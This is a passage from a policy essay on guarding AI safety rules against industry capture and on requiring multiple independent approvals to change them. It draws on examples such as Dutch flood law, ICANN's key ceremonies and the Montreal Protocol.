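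These results suggest that money has trouble beating public opinion on an issue that voters care about. They are weaker evidence about obscure changes to a law, on which most voters have no opinion. Much of the networks' spending in the general election also went to candidates who were certain to win. That spending could do little to change the results, but it may earn the gratitude of people who will vote on AI bills. And a legislator who watched the campaign against Bores may decide to avoid AI legislation. Nobody can yet tell whether any legislators' votes will change, because the new Congress has not met.

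### Careers and the small pool of experts

Companies can influence scientific panels through their members' careers. In 10 of Wei's 17 interviews, experts raised companies' influence over academics, who often need industry money, data or computing power to study large models. One AI ethics researcher described asking a group of corporate critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

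Carnegie's November 2026 report on California's SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, shows how closely AI policy experts, companies and regulators are connected. Six of its 18 contributors had changed jobs by the time it appeared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the expert group behind the law, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Michael Chen had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under the law. Two others had moved to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and one to a research institute.

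These moves show that the same few people advise governments, work for the companies and join the bodies that fund or check them. They are not evidence of capture. The report disclosed them, nothing suggests that they changed its conclusions, and a state probably benefits from hiring someone who has studied its law closely. A government that excluded everyone with such ties might also struggle to fill a panel. The EU panel's conflict-of-interest rules don't help much, because a declaration of interests can't list a job that hasn't been offered yet.

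### Pressure on regulators

Regulators have the same hiring problem, and usually have less money than the companies they oversee. Understaffed agencies have to borrow expertise, and one of Wei's interviewees said some government posts depend on outside funding. Officials also leave for industry. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act.

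Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a company that wants a lax federal commission can concentrate on influencing one person, the president. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a running tracker of political donations, lists President Trump as the candidate who received the most from AI industry sources, with $42 million. This doesn't show that the money bought any decision, but it does show how much would depend on a single official if Congress gave a federal regulator power over AI thresholds.

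### Assemblies and persuasive AI

An outsider can try to steer a citizens' assembly by influencing which witnesses it hears and which questions it considers. The organisers of Belgium's AI panel controlled both without having to approach any member.

Persuasive AI may make it easier to approach members at home between sessions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

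Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, but a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21.

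Suppose 55% of the public would oppose Proposal A after hearing the evidence. An assembly of 101 would then have a majority against it about 84% of the time. If a point means one person in 100 changing sides, covert persuasion of every member would lower that chance to about 79%, and one open conversation with each member would lower it almost to zero. This is a worst case, because assembly members hear witnesses from several sides and spend days discussing what they heard. Neither experiment tested people in those conditions. Panel members and legislators' staff also use chatbots, so panels and legislatures face this danger too.

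The numbers also measure only how far people's opinions moved, not whether they got worse. A chatbot with good arguments might improve an assembly's judgement. But some of the most widely used chatbots belong to the companies that an AI safety rule would bind. An assembly that gives its members an AI assistant should therefore let critics of the industry examine the assistant's instructions first.

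### Governments and campaigners

Carpenter and Moss accept that other groups, such as labour unions or activists, can also capture regulation. The same tests should apply to them. A campaign group that wins a strict rule through better evidence has persuaded the regulator, not captured it. It would be capture if the group repeatedly won rules that the public would reject after weighing the costs, and did so by placing allies on panels or threatening officials with bad publicity.

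Campaigners for stronger AI safety rules can outspend their opponents. *Fortune* (2026) reported that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the elections by June 2026, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. Some of the pro-safety money comes from Anthropic, which might gain if rules burdened its competitors more than itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, universities and health care providers, who could all try to sway a central regulator.

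Governments can steer expert bodies by choosing who sits on them. In 2017 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. Courts rejected the policy in 2020. In 2021 the next administration's EPA head dismissed every member of two committees and appointed new members. Both said they were protecting the integrity of the advice. An elected government may choose its advisers, but it misleads the public if it selects them for their conclusions and then presents those conclusions as independent science. The Commission could also steer the EU panel this way, because it decides whether to renew members who want a second term.

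### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest on its own. Senior members of the European Commission register their meetings, so outsiders could calculate that 77% of their 2023 meetings on AI were with industry, but disclosure did not change that proportion. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Donors can also conceal their identities. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, describes more than $30 million passing through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. A required public record of who proposed each change to a bill would be more useful, and would have settled the question that Wiener's office could not answer.

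Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they lobby their former colleagues. Former US senators must wait two years and former House members one. The delay makes hiring former officials less valuable to a company, but it also makes public service less attractive to people who could earn far more in industry. That is a serious drawback when so few people have the necessary expertise. A government could reduce it by paying people during the wait.

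Public money is the most direct way to reduce dependence on company information, because it can pay for staff, independent tests and computing power. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the Legislature funds it. The University of California may also accept private donations for it, so AI companies could pay for some of the equipment meant to make researchers less dependent on them.

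Rotation makes relationships with officials less valuable, but it also removes experienced people and gives them reason to think about their next job. A single long, non-renewable term may work better. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they need not please the governments that chose them. The drawback is that a bad appointment also lasts eight years.

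Even when members are chosen by lot, organisers can influence a body through their choice of expert witnesses. They could instead let opposing groups each pick half of the witnesses, as the two sides do in a trial. Governments can also use lotteries to assign auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. Under the existing system, factories hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The Illinois frontier AI law requires each large developer to hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's existing system.

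## Requiring several independent approvals

Lotteries and cooling-off periods make a single body harder to capture, but it may still fail, through capture or honest error. Another approach is to require several bodies to approve a change to a safety rule before it takes effect.

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a change needs the approval of at least *k* out of *n* bodies. Three-of-three requires unanimity, while two-of-three lets any two bodies overrule the third. Consultation is weaker because a consulted body can object but can't block the change. The European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but it takes effect if neither objects, whereas a *k*-of-*n* rule treats silence as refusal.

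The bodies must also be independent. If one president can dismiss the heads of three offices, their three approvals amount to one, because the president can replace anyone who refuses. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the heads of most federal agencies that could regulate AI. In California, requiring both the governor and the director of the Office of Emergency Services to approve a change would add little, since the governor appoints the director.

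### What extra approvals do to mistakes

Suppose a scientific panel, a regulator and a legislature each approve 20% of harmful changes and block 20% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

- **All three must approve.** A harmful change passes only if all three make a mistake, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. A good change passes only if none does, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so this rule blocks 48.8% of good changes.
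- **Two of the three must approve.** A harmful change passes if exactly two make a mistake, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%), or if all three do (0.8%). The total is 10.4%. The same sum gives the share of good changes that the rule blocks, also 10.4%.

Requiring three approvals instead of two therefore stops 9.6 more of every 100 harmful changes, but it also blocks 38.4 more of every 100 good ones, four times as many. If half of all proposals are harmful, requiring all three is justified only when a harmful change does more than four times as much damage as a good one does good. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, it must do more than 36 times as much. Loosening a rule may well meet that condition if it could lead to a catastrophe, but correcting a reporting form won't.

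### Shared mistakes

The 0.8% depends on the three bodies making their mistakes separately. Suppose instead that 5% of the time a common cause, such as a misleading report that all three rely on, makes every body wrongly approve a harmful change. Each body's overall error rate is still 20%. In the other 95% of cases, each must then err at a rate *q* that satisfies

0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.20

so *q* is about 15.8%. All three err by coincidence in *q*³, or about 0.4%, of those cases. Unanimity therefore lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 5.4%, of harmful changes, nearly seven times as many as before.

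Independence matters more than the number of approvals, because adding bodies barely helps when their mistakes share a common cause. With five bodies and the same common cause, unanimity still lets through about 5.0% of bad changes, and it blocks 67% of good ones if mistakes about those are independent. Two bodies with no common cause let through 4% of bad changes and block only 36% of good ones.

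A panel, a regulator and a legislative committee reviewing Proposal A, which would raise the compute threshold tenfold, would all make the same mistake if they relied on outsiders' inflated estimates of Anthropic's compute. They could also share an error if they used the same AI model to summarise the evidence or drew their advisers from the same small pool of experts. Requiring more approvals would not correct the faulty information, just as adding members to a citizens' assembly would not correct a misleading briefing they all heard.

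Legislators could make the bodies more independent by having different people appoint each one, funding them from separate budgets and letting each commission its own tests. If the legislature votes last and knows that the panel and the regulator have approved, its members may simply follow. To avoid this, the bodies could submit their decisions under seal and publish them on the same day. They would still need to share evidence, since withholding facts from one body would make its judgement worse.

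### The cost of agreeing

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. If any resident could order the city to repair their own street, for example, everyone would pay for far too many repairs. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

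In a hypothetical group of 100 people, *N* members must agree to each decision. The external cost is 100 − *N* and the decision-making cost is *N*²/100. The total is lowest at *N* = 50, where it is 50 + 25 = 75, so the group should require about half its members to agree. If its decisions could do three times as much harm, the external cost would be 3 × (100 − *N*). The total would then fall from 175 at *N* = 50 to 100 at *N* = 100, so the group should require unanimity.

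Different decisions therefore need different rules. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could seriously damage them, such as changes to their property rights. Their example is a landowner seeking a zoning exemption, which may require nearly all the neighbours to agree. Proposal B would double the share of compute that developers may devote to AI research done by AI systems. It somewhat resembles the zoning case, except that the people affected are everyone in the world. They can't all be asked, so several public bodies have to stand in for them.

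*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the two costs need not produce one best rule. Several rules can tie for the lowest total, or the total can be lowest at unanimity or when people are left to decide privately. Nobody has measured these costs for AI rules, so a legislature can't use the theory to choose between requiring two approvals and three. The theory is more useful for explaining why the last approval is so hard to get.

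When a group needs only some of its members to agree, it can respond to unreasonable demands by seeking another member's agreement instead, but when it needs everyone, any member can withhold consent and hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn members to gain the most, and thought the time and effort spent bargaining in a large group might grow without limit.

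Unanimity also protects people only from what their government does to them. If legislators need everyone's consent to restrict a dangerous company and don't get it, the public still bears the risk the company creates. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for this by comparing the costs of collective decisions with those of leaving the matter to private choice. In AI, leaving the matter to private choice could result in a catastrophe, so requiring many approvals is much easier to defend for loosening a rule than for tightening one.

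### Counting the people who can say no

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he counts one in Greece, where parliament alone changes the law, and three in the United States: the House, the Senate and the president. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

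Suppose the compute threshold is 10^25 operations. The panel would prefer 10^24, the regulator 10^26 and the legislature 10^27, and each will accept any change that brings the threshold closer to its preferred figure, counting in powers of ten. If only the regulator and the legislature have a veto, they can agree on a threshold between 10^25 and 10^27, so Proposal A could pass. If the panel also has a veto, no change can pass, because the panel would reject any increase and the other two would reject any decrease.

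Now suppose that only the panel and the legislature have vetoes. They are already deadlocked, so also giving a veto to the regulator, whose preferences lie between theirs, changes nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In France, for example, the president must sign certain government decrees. This requirement makes no difference when the president belongs to the governing majority. When President François Mitterrand faced a hostile majority and refused to sign, the government had to pass the measures through parliament instead.

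A legislature that wants an extra veto to make a difference should therefore give it to a body likely to disagree with the existing ones. A second panel of similar scientists would mostly catch careless errors, while a citizens' assembly might want something neither the regulator nor the legislature wants. Party labels are an imperfect guide to whether two bodies will disagree. Democrats controlled both houses of California's legislature when Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed its first frontier AI bill. Tsebelis accepts that absorption works less neatly in the United States, where parties are less disciplined.

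The same theory explains why removing vetoes makes change easier. For years, EU governments made nearly all their decisions unanimously. The Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, let a qualified majority decide many questions, and within five years the EU had passed hundreds of laws to complete its single market. Tsebelis points out that whether a looser procedure is an improvement depends on whether one likes the results.

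### Constitutions that are hard to change

The largest body of evidence on what happens to rules that are difficult to amend comes from constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. Half ended within 18 years, and only 19% lasted 50 years. Ease of amendment was among the strongest predictors of survival. Other things being equal, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend.

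Elkins and colleagues argue that a leader who can't amend a constitution may get rid of it. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments past hostile legislators, and both replaced the constitution with one that let them stay in office longer. Elkins and colleagues also expect rigid constitutions to do worse where technology changes quickly, which is discouraging for a rigid AI law. Norway's constitution, by contrast, has lasted more than 200 years, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute mainly to how easy it is to change, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

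Tsebelis (2021) disputes this evidence in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objecting that such studies include dictatorships, where amendment rules hardly constrain anyone, and that they infer flexibility partly from how often people amended a constitution. The same researchers' later book found that very flexible constitutions also die sooner, which Tsebelis doubts. Among 94 democracies, Tsebelis found that strict procedures made important amendments rare, while easy procedures allowed but did not guarantee them. Of the nine constitutions in that group that had lasted over a century, six were flexible and three, including the American one, were very rigid.

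How long a safety rule survives is also a poor measure of its success. The constitutions of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia stayed in force after presidents amended them to remove limits on their own re-election. An AI law that officials can loosen at will might likewise stay in force for decades without protecting anyone.

Frustrated politicians could still go around a strict procedure. A legislature can repeal a law requiring three approvals by passing another ordinary law. In California, voters could protect the procedure from the Legislature by passing it as a ballot initiative, which the Legislature cannot amend without voters' consent unless the initiative provides otherwise. An initiative would not protect the procedure from Congress, which can override state rules and considered doing so in 2025.

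### Missile keys

In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn separate keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers are independent of each other but not of the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The arrangement therefore protects against an officer who goes mad or acts alone, but not against a bad order from the president.

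Extra checks can also make people careless. In August 2007, an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it. Airmen at several stages had skipped inspections that would have revealed the warheads, which nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because each guard might rely on the others.

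The same thing could happen to three bodies that review AI rules. If each became complacent and approved 40% of harmful changes instead of 20%, requiring unanimity would let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, eight times as many as before. That is still fewer than the 20% that one careful body would let through. The three together would do worse than one careful body only if each approved more than about 58% of harmful changes. A common cause of error is therefore a more serious worry than complacency, although complacency makes a common cause more likely, because a body that does no tests of its own will probably rely on someone else's.

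### The internet's master key

The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and a cryptographic master key helps computers detect forged addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires at least three of seven outside officers to take part whenever anyone uses the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no ties to the companies that run the system. Recovering the key from backup requires five of the seven people who hold a separate set of secret shares.

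The system's designers wanted it to be available as well as secure, so they required only three of the seven officers to attend. If each officer had a 10% chance of missing a meeting, independently of the others, fewer than three would turn up only about once in 5,700 meetings. But in April 2020 the pandemic stopped nearly everyone from travelling at the same time. The board of ICANN, the non-profit organisation responsible for the system, warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*).

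ICANN had spread the officers around the world to make collusion harder. In the presentation *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020) called that dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat. ICANN had a procedure for working without the officers but had not clearly defined when it applied. Four of the seven sent their credentials to ICANN staff in Los Angeles and took part by video. Staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year (ICANN, *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*).

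The outside officers could watch and interrupt, but the staff in the room held everything needed to use the key. One critic, Sergey Myasoedov, told ICANN that using the key without the officers present was bad for trust. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that trust did not depend on the officers alone, because anyone could watch the ceremony and an outside firm audited it. There is no sign that anyone misused the key, but the emergency removed much of the independence the design was meant to guarantee, and a less trustworthy organisation could have exploited that.

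### Advice and consent for government AI

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published one of the most detailed proposals for adding an approval to decisions about AI. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the president obtain Congress's approval before using AI in the functions of government that are easiest to abuse. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The procedure would work like this:

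1. Congress lists these functions and bans AI from them by default. It exempts testing and less worrying systems, such as narrow ones built for a single kind of task.
2. The president sends Congress a proposal for one system, with its technical design, its test results and rules on who may use it for what.
3. Congress negotiates changes and passes a law allowing that system. It can add an expiry date, or make the approval void if officials ignore the safeguards.
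4. The ban stays in place for every other system.

O'Keefe argues that human staff now act as a check on presidents, because soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders and fear prosecution. AI systems built to obey would do neither, and a few of them could eventually do the work of whole departments. The Senate already confirms the heads of those departments, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should examine the systems too. Judging a particular system is also easier than writing rules in advance for every possible system.

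O'Keefe responds to the objection that Congress is too gridlocked for this by arguing that automating the government without more oversight would be disastrous. Congress could also create its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. More staff would help members understand the proposals but would not make the parties agree. The default answers the objection better, because deadlock would leave the government without a new tool rather than the public without protection. That is reasonable when the tool could be used to persecute opponents, but deadlock could also delay a tool that would catch murderers.

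The proposal still has two weaknesses. Enacting the original ban would take either a president willing to give up power or a Congress united enough for two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, which is unusual. And when one disciplined party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, the three approvals come close to being a single approval, so the minority's experts could expose a dangerous system but couldn't stop it.

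The proposal covers the government's own use of AI, not safety rules for developers, but its structure could suit Proposal B. The cap would stay in place by default, and a law could raise it for one developer for a limited time, based on evidence about that developer's safeguards. This would take far fewer votes than approving government systems, because only a few companies are large enough to matter.

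### Joint approval by institutions or countries

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, came close to a two-of-two rule, since a state agency would have needed the agreement of the Board of Frontier Models to change the compute thresholds. The board's mixed membership would have brought in different kinds of knowledge, but a majority of the board could have blocked the agency from updating an outdated threshold.

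Countries could also hold the approvals. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a cap on AI self-improvement, and either could veto an increase. Their interests differ so much that neither would come under the other's control, and they would be unlikely to both make a mistake by trusting the same company's figures. But treaties usually let a country leave. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after giving the required six months' notice. A government that can't get its partner to agree to a higher cap may do the same, though the notice period would give the other side time to respond.

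### Proposal B under strain

Suppose, then, that Proposal B needs the approval of a panel, a regulator and a legislature.

Deadlock would leave the existing cap in place. That is safer if a proposed increase is harmful, but the three bodies would also block almost half of the beneficial increases. Deadlock is more dangerous when the proposal is to halve the cap, because the same rule would block 48.8% of the reductions the public needed.

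Supporters of an increase could also keep trying. If they proposed a harmful one every quarter and the bodies judged it afresh each time, it would have about a 15% chance of passing at least once in five years (1 − 0.992^20), or about 89% under a two-of-three rule (1 − 0.896^20). These figures are too high if the bodies remember why they refused, but the risk from repeated attempts is a reason to make supporters wait or produce new evidence before trying again. At the same error rate, the single official in California's bill, who would review the cap every quarter, would have a 59% chance of approving a harmful increase within one year.

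**Hostage-taking** means withholding approval to extract something unrelated. In December 2023 Hungary blocked €50 billion in EU aid to Ukraine, which needed every government's agreement. The day before, the European Commission had released about €10 billion it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions, while critics called the release a surrender to blackmail. Hungary dropped its veto in February 2024. A legislator could refuse to support Proposal B until a developer promised to build a data centre in the legislator's district.

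A body can have good reason to make demands before approving a change. For example, a panel that withheld approval until Anthropic showed it the evidence redacted from METR's report would be doing its job. To keep bodies from using their veto to extract unrelated concessions, the law could limit the reasons for refusal to published safety criteria and require each body to state its reasons. A two-of-three rule would also reduce this leverage, because no body could block a change alone, but it would let through 13 times as many harmful changes as requiring all three approvals.

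A captured veto is harder to deal with because its effect depends on the direction of the change. The table shows the effect when a company controls one of the three bodies and the other two keep their 20% error rates.

| Approvals needed | Harmful increases in the cap that pass | Needed reductions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4% | 100% |
| Two of three | 36% | 36% |
| Any one | 100% | 4% |

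If all three bodies must approve every change, a company that controls one of them can do little to secure an increase, but it can block every reduction. From 1652, a single member of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid members to do so, and many sessions in the 18th century passed no laws at all. Parliament abolished this veto in 1791, four years before the state ceased to exist.

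Judging by the table, an increase should require all three bodies and a reduction only one, so that a captured body would succeed only 4% of the time in either direction. But that gives a lot of power to whoever wants the strictest rules. If campaigners against AI controlled one body, they could cut the cap whenever they liked and veto every attempt to restore it. A reduction ordered by one body should therefore expire after a few months unless a second body agrees to keep it. This still follows the approach of tightening quickly and loosening slowly.

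A unanimity rule is hardest to maintain in **emergencies**. A developer might say that it needs to double its automated research immediately to repair a security flaw that attackers are already using. Three bodies could take months to agree, even if they worked at the same time. They could partly solve this by giving approval in advance, as ICANN did with its nine months of signatures. They could agree on a temporary increase for defensive work, with a fixed size and an expiry date, and on the evidence that would trigger it.

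Someone would still have to decide whether the conditions had been met, and that person alone would control whether the cap could rise. It shouldn't be the developer or an official who already wants a higher cap. The three bodies could name an evaluator and several substitutes in advance, from different organisations, so that an illness or resignation did not leave the decision to whoever happened to be available.

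## Dividing the power between experts and elected bodies

When three bodies must approve the same change, each has to judge all of it, including the parts it understands least. Lawmakers can instead have scientists work out what a change would do and elected members decide whether to accept it. Governments have done this in several ways, for hazards ranging from floods to drugs, with very mixed results.

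### Parliament sets the risk and engineers set the test

In the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, parliament sets the limits on flood risk. Under a law in force since 2017, anyone living behind a major dike should have a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000 by 2050. Stricter limits apply where a flood would kill many people at once or ruin a large part of the economy. The government proposed the limits and parliament voted on them. Engineers then wrote the method for calculating whether a dike is strong enough, which the ministry can update without a new law. The engineers cannot veto the limits, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes the results. Inspectors have since found that well over 1,000 kilometres of dike fall short, and the government plans to strengthen them by 2050.

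A legislature could set the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe and let a regulator choose the safety thresholds to meet it, following the central bankers' distinction between goals and instruments. This division works for dikes because engineers can calculate from more than a century of water levels, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If the legislature capped the yearly chance of one at 1 in 100,000, the regulator could justify almost any threshold by choosing a suitable estimate, and so would be deciding how much risk to accept.

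A legislature would do better to set a limit that scientists can test. For example, before a regulator exempts a group of models, the law could require 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them can help someone make a biological weapon. A scientific panel would then have to test 59 representative models and find that none can do this, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If legislators wanted 99% confidence, the panel would need 90 clean tests. By setting the confidence level, elected members would make the judgement about inductive risk.

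### Accepting or rejecting a whole package

By the 1980s most American politicians agreed that the armed forces had too many bases, but members of Congress kept protecting the ones in their own districts. Congress therefore gave the choice to independent commissions. From 1991 the Defense Department proposed a list of closures, and a commission held hearings and revised it. The president could accept or reject only the whole list. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress blocked the whole list within 45 days.

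Five rounds of U.S. military base closures between 1988 and 2005 shut more than 350 installations. Congress never blocked a list of proposed closures, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so. Blocking a list would also have been hard, since the president, who had already approved it, could veto the attempt.

The main weakness of voting on a whole package is that legislators can't remove one bad item. A commission could put Proposal B, which would double the share of compute that developers may use for AI research done by AI systems, into a package of popular safety measures. Members who opposed it would have to vote against the whole package. Legislators can also approve mistaken cost estimates this way. The 2005 round of U.S. military base closures cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion.

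The base commissions also had an advantage that an AI commission would lack. Nearly everyone wanted fewer bases and disagreed only about which ones to close, whereas people disagree about whether to loosen AI rules at all.

### Comply or explain

Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the government has to set a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period. The Climate Change Committee, a group of scientists and economists, recommends the limit. Ministers decide, but they have to publish their reasons if they choose a different figure, and both houses of Parliament must approve the limit. Ministers adopted the recommended figure for each of the first six periods.

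The procedure can be very quick. On May 2, 2019 the committee recommended raising the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, and the new target became law eight weeks later. The House of Commons debated it for about 90 minutes, very little for a decision of that size, and did not hold a formal vote. Acting on the targets has been harder. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its limits were unlawful.

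That gap between promise and action would matter less for a compute threshold, which changes companies' duties as soon as it takes effect. The greater danger for AI is that a duty to explain barely restrains a government that has already decided. A minister who wanted Proposal A, which would raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, could reject the experts' objections by writing that other countries had looser rules.

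California's legislators can now ignore the yearly recommendations of the state's Department of Technology without explaining why. Requiring them to explain would add almost no burden.

### Scientists recommend and countries vote

Treaties sort narcotic drugs into lists, called schedules, with different levels of control. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose moving a drug. A WHO expert committee studies the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the 53 countries on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on it. Under the main treaty, adopted in 1961, they may accept or reject the recommendation but not change it. Any party to the treaty can then ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

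Cannabis had been in the strictest schedule, alongside heroin, since 1961, but the WHO committee did not formally review the evidence until 2018. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing it from that schedule. The commission postponed the vote twice, then approved the change in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It did not adopt the WHO's five other recommendations on cannabis.

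If one country had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the change would have failed, even though the evidence was the same. Countries mostly voted according to their own drug policies, which is the chief weakness of this design. A scientific recommendation can put a question on the agenda, but it has much less influence on the vote itself. The result also depended on the voting rule. A second drug treaty, from 1971, requires two-thirds of the commission's members, or 36 votes, so 27 would not have been enough under that rule.

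### Adjusting a treaty without ratifying it again

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a faster procedure. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists assess the evidence at least every four years. On that basis, countries can propose an "adjustment" to the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can pass the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

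Originally, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this safeguard with the two majorities. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would face the same choice. If they weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone.

In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban in richer countries from 1996. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, always by consensus. One set, adopted on December 7, 1995, took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the notice required before a meeting, the process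 takes at least a year.

The procedure's weakness is that it can bind a country to a decision its parliament never saw. Governments tolerated this for ozone because they agreed on the goal and companies had found substitutes for CFCs. Neither is true of advanced AI. The procedure can also loosen rules. In 2018 the parties used it to make a sensible exception, allowing small amounts of some restricted chemicals for fire-fighting equipment and rocket engines.

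### Expert review, consultation and then a vote

Some women have faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, and can pass severe diseases to their children. Doctors can avoid this by combining the parents' genetic material with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. British law banned the use of such eggs and embryos in treatment but let ministers propose regulations to permit it.

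In Britain, an expert panel reviewed the safety of mitochondrial donation in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, consulted the public, partly through workshops where people heard and discussed the evidence. Ministers then consulted on draft regulations and put them to Parliament, which could accept or reject them but not amend them. In February 2015 members of both houses, who were free to vote as they chose, approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. Parliament left the authority to license clinics and approve each patient. In July 2025 doctors reported that eight babies had been born using the technique.

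Unlike Britain's net zero target, this decision followed a long public argument. The design's chief weakness is its slowness. The reviews took nearly four years, and at its recent growth rate, the compute used to train leading models would rise more than 600-fold in that time. Most people who answered the ministers' consultation opposed the regulations, while those in the regulator's workshops were broadly in favour. Officials therefore have some influence over the result when they choose between an open consultation and organised workshops.

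### A UN panel without a rule to revise

The United Nations has begun to pair scientists with politicians on AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Governments met in Geneva on July 6 and 7 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Secretary-General António Guterres said would begin "to turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026).

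The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't make rules. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share best practices, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the co-chairs then summarized what had been said and where views seemed to converge, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel, told UN News (2026) that the UN could provide a joint solution, but asked, "will its Member States move?" The title of a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that division between the US and China might prevent this.

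Setting up the UN's AI panel before there is a treaty may be reasonable. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreed on a climate treaty four years later. But the ozone panels have influence because the parties to the ozone treaty have to meet and can change its binding limits, and the AI panel has no such limits to assess.

### Radical optionality

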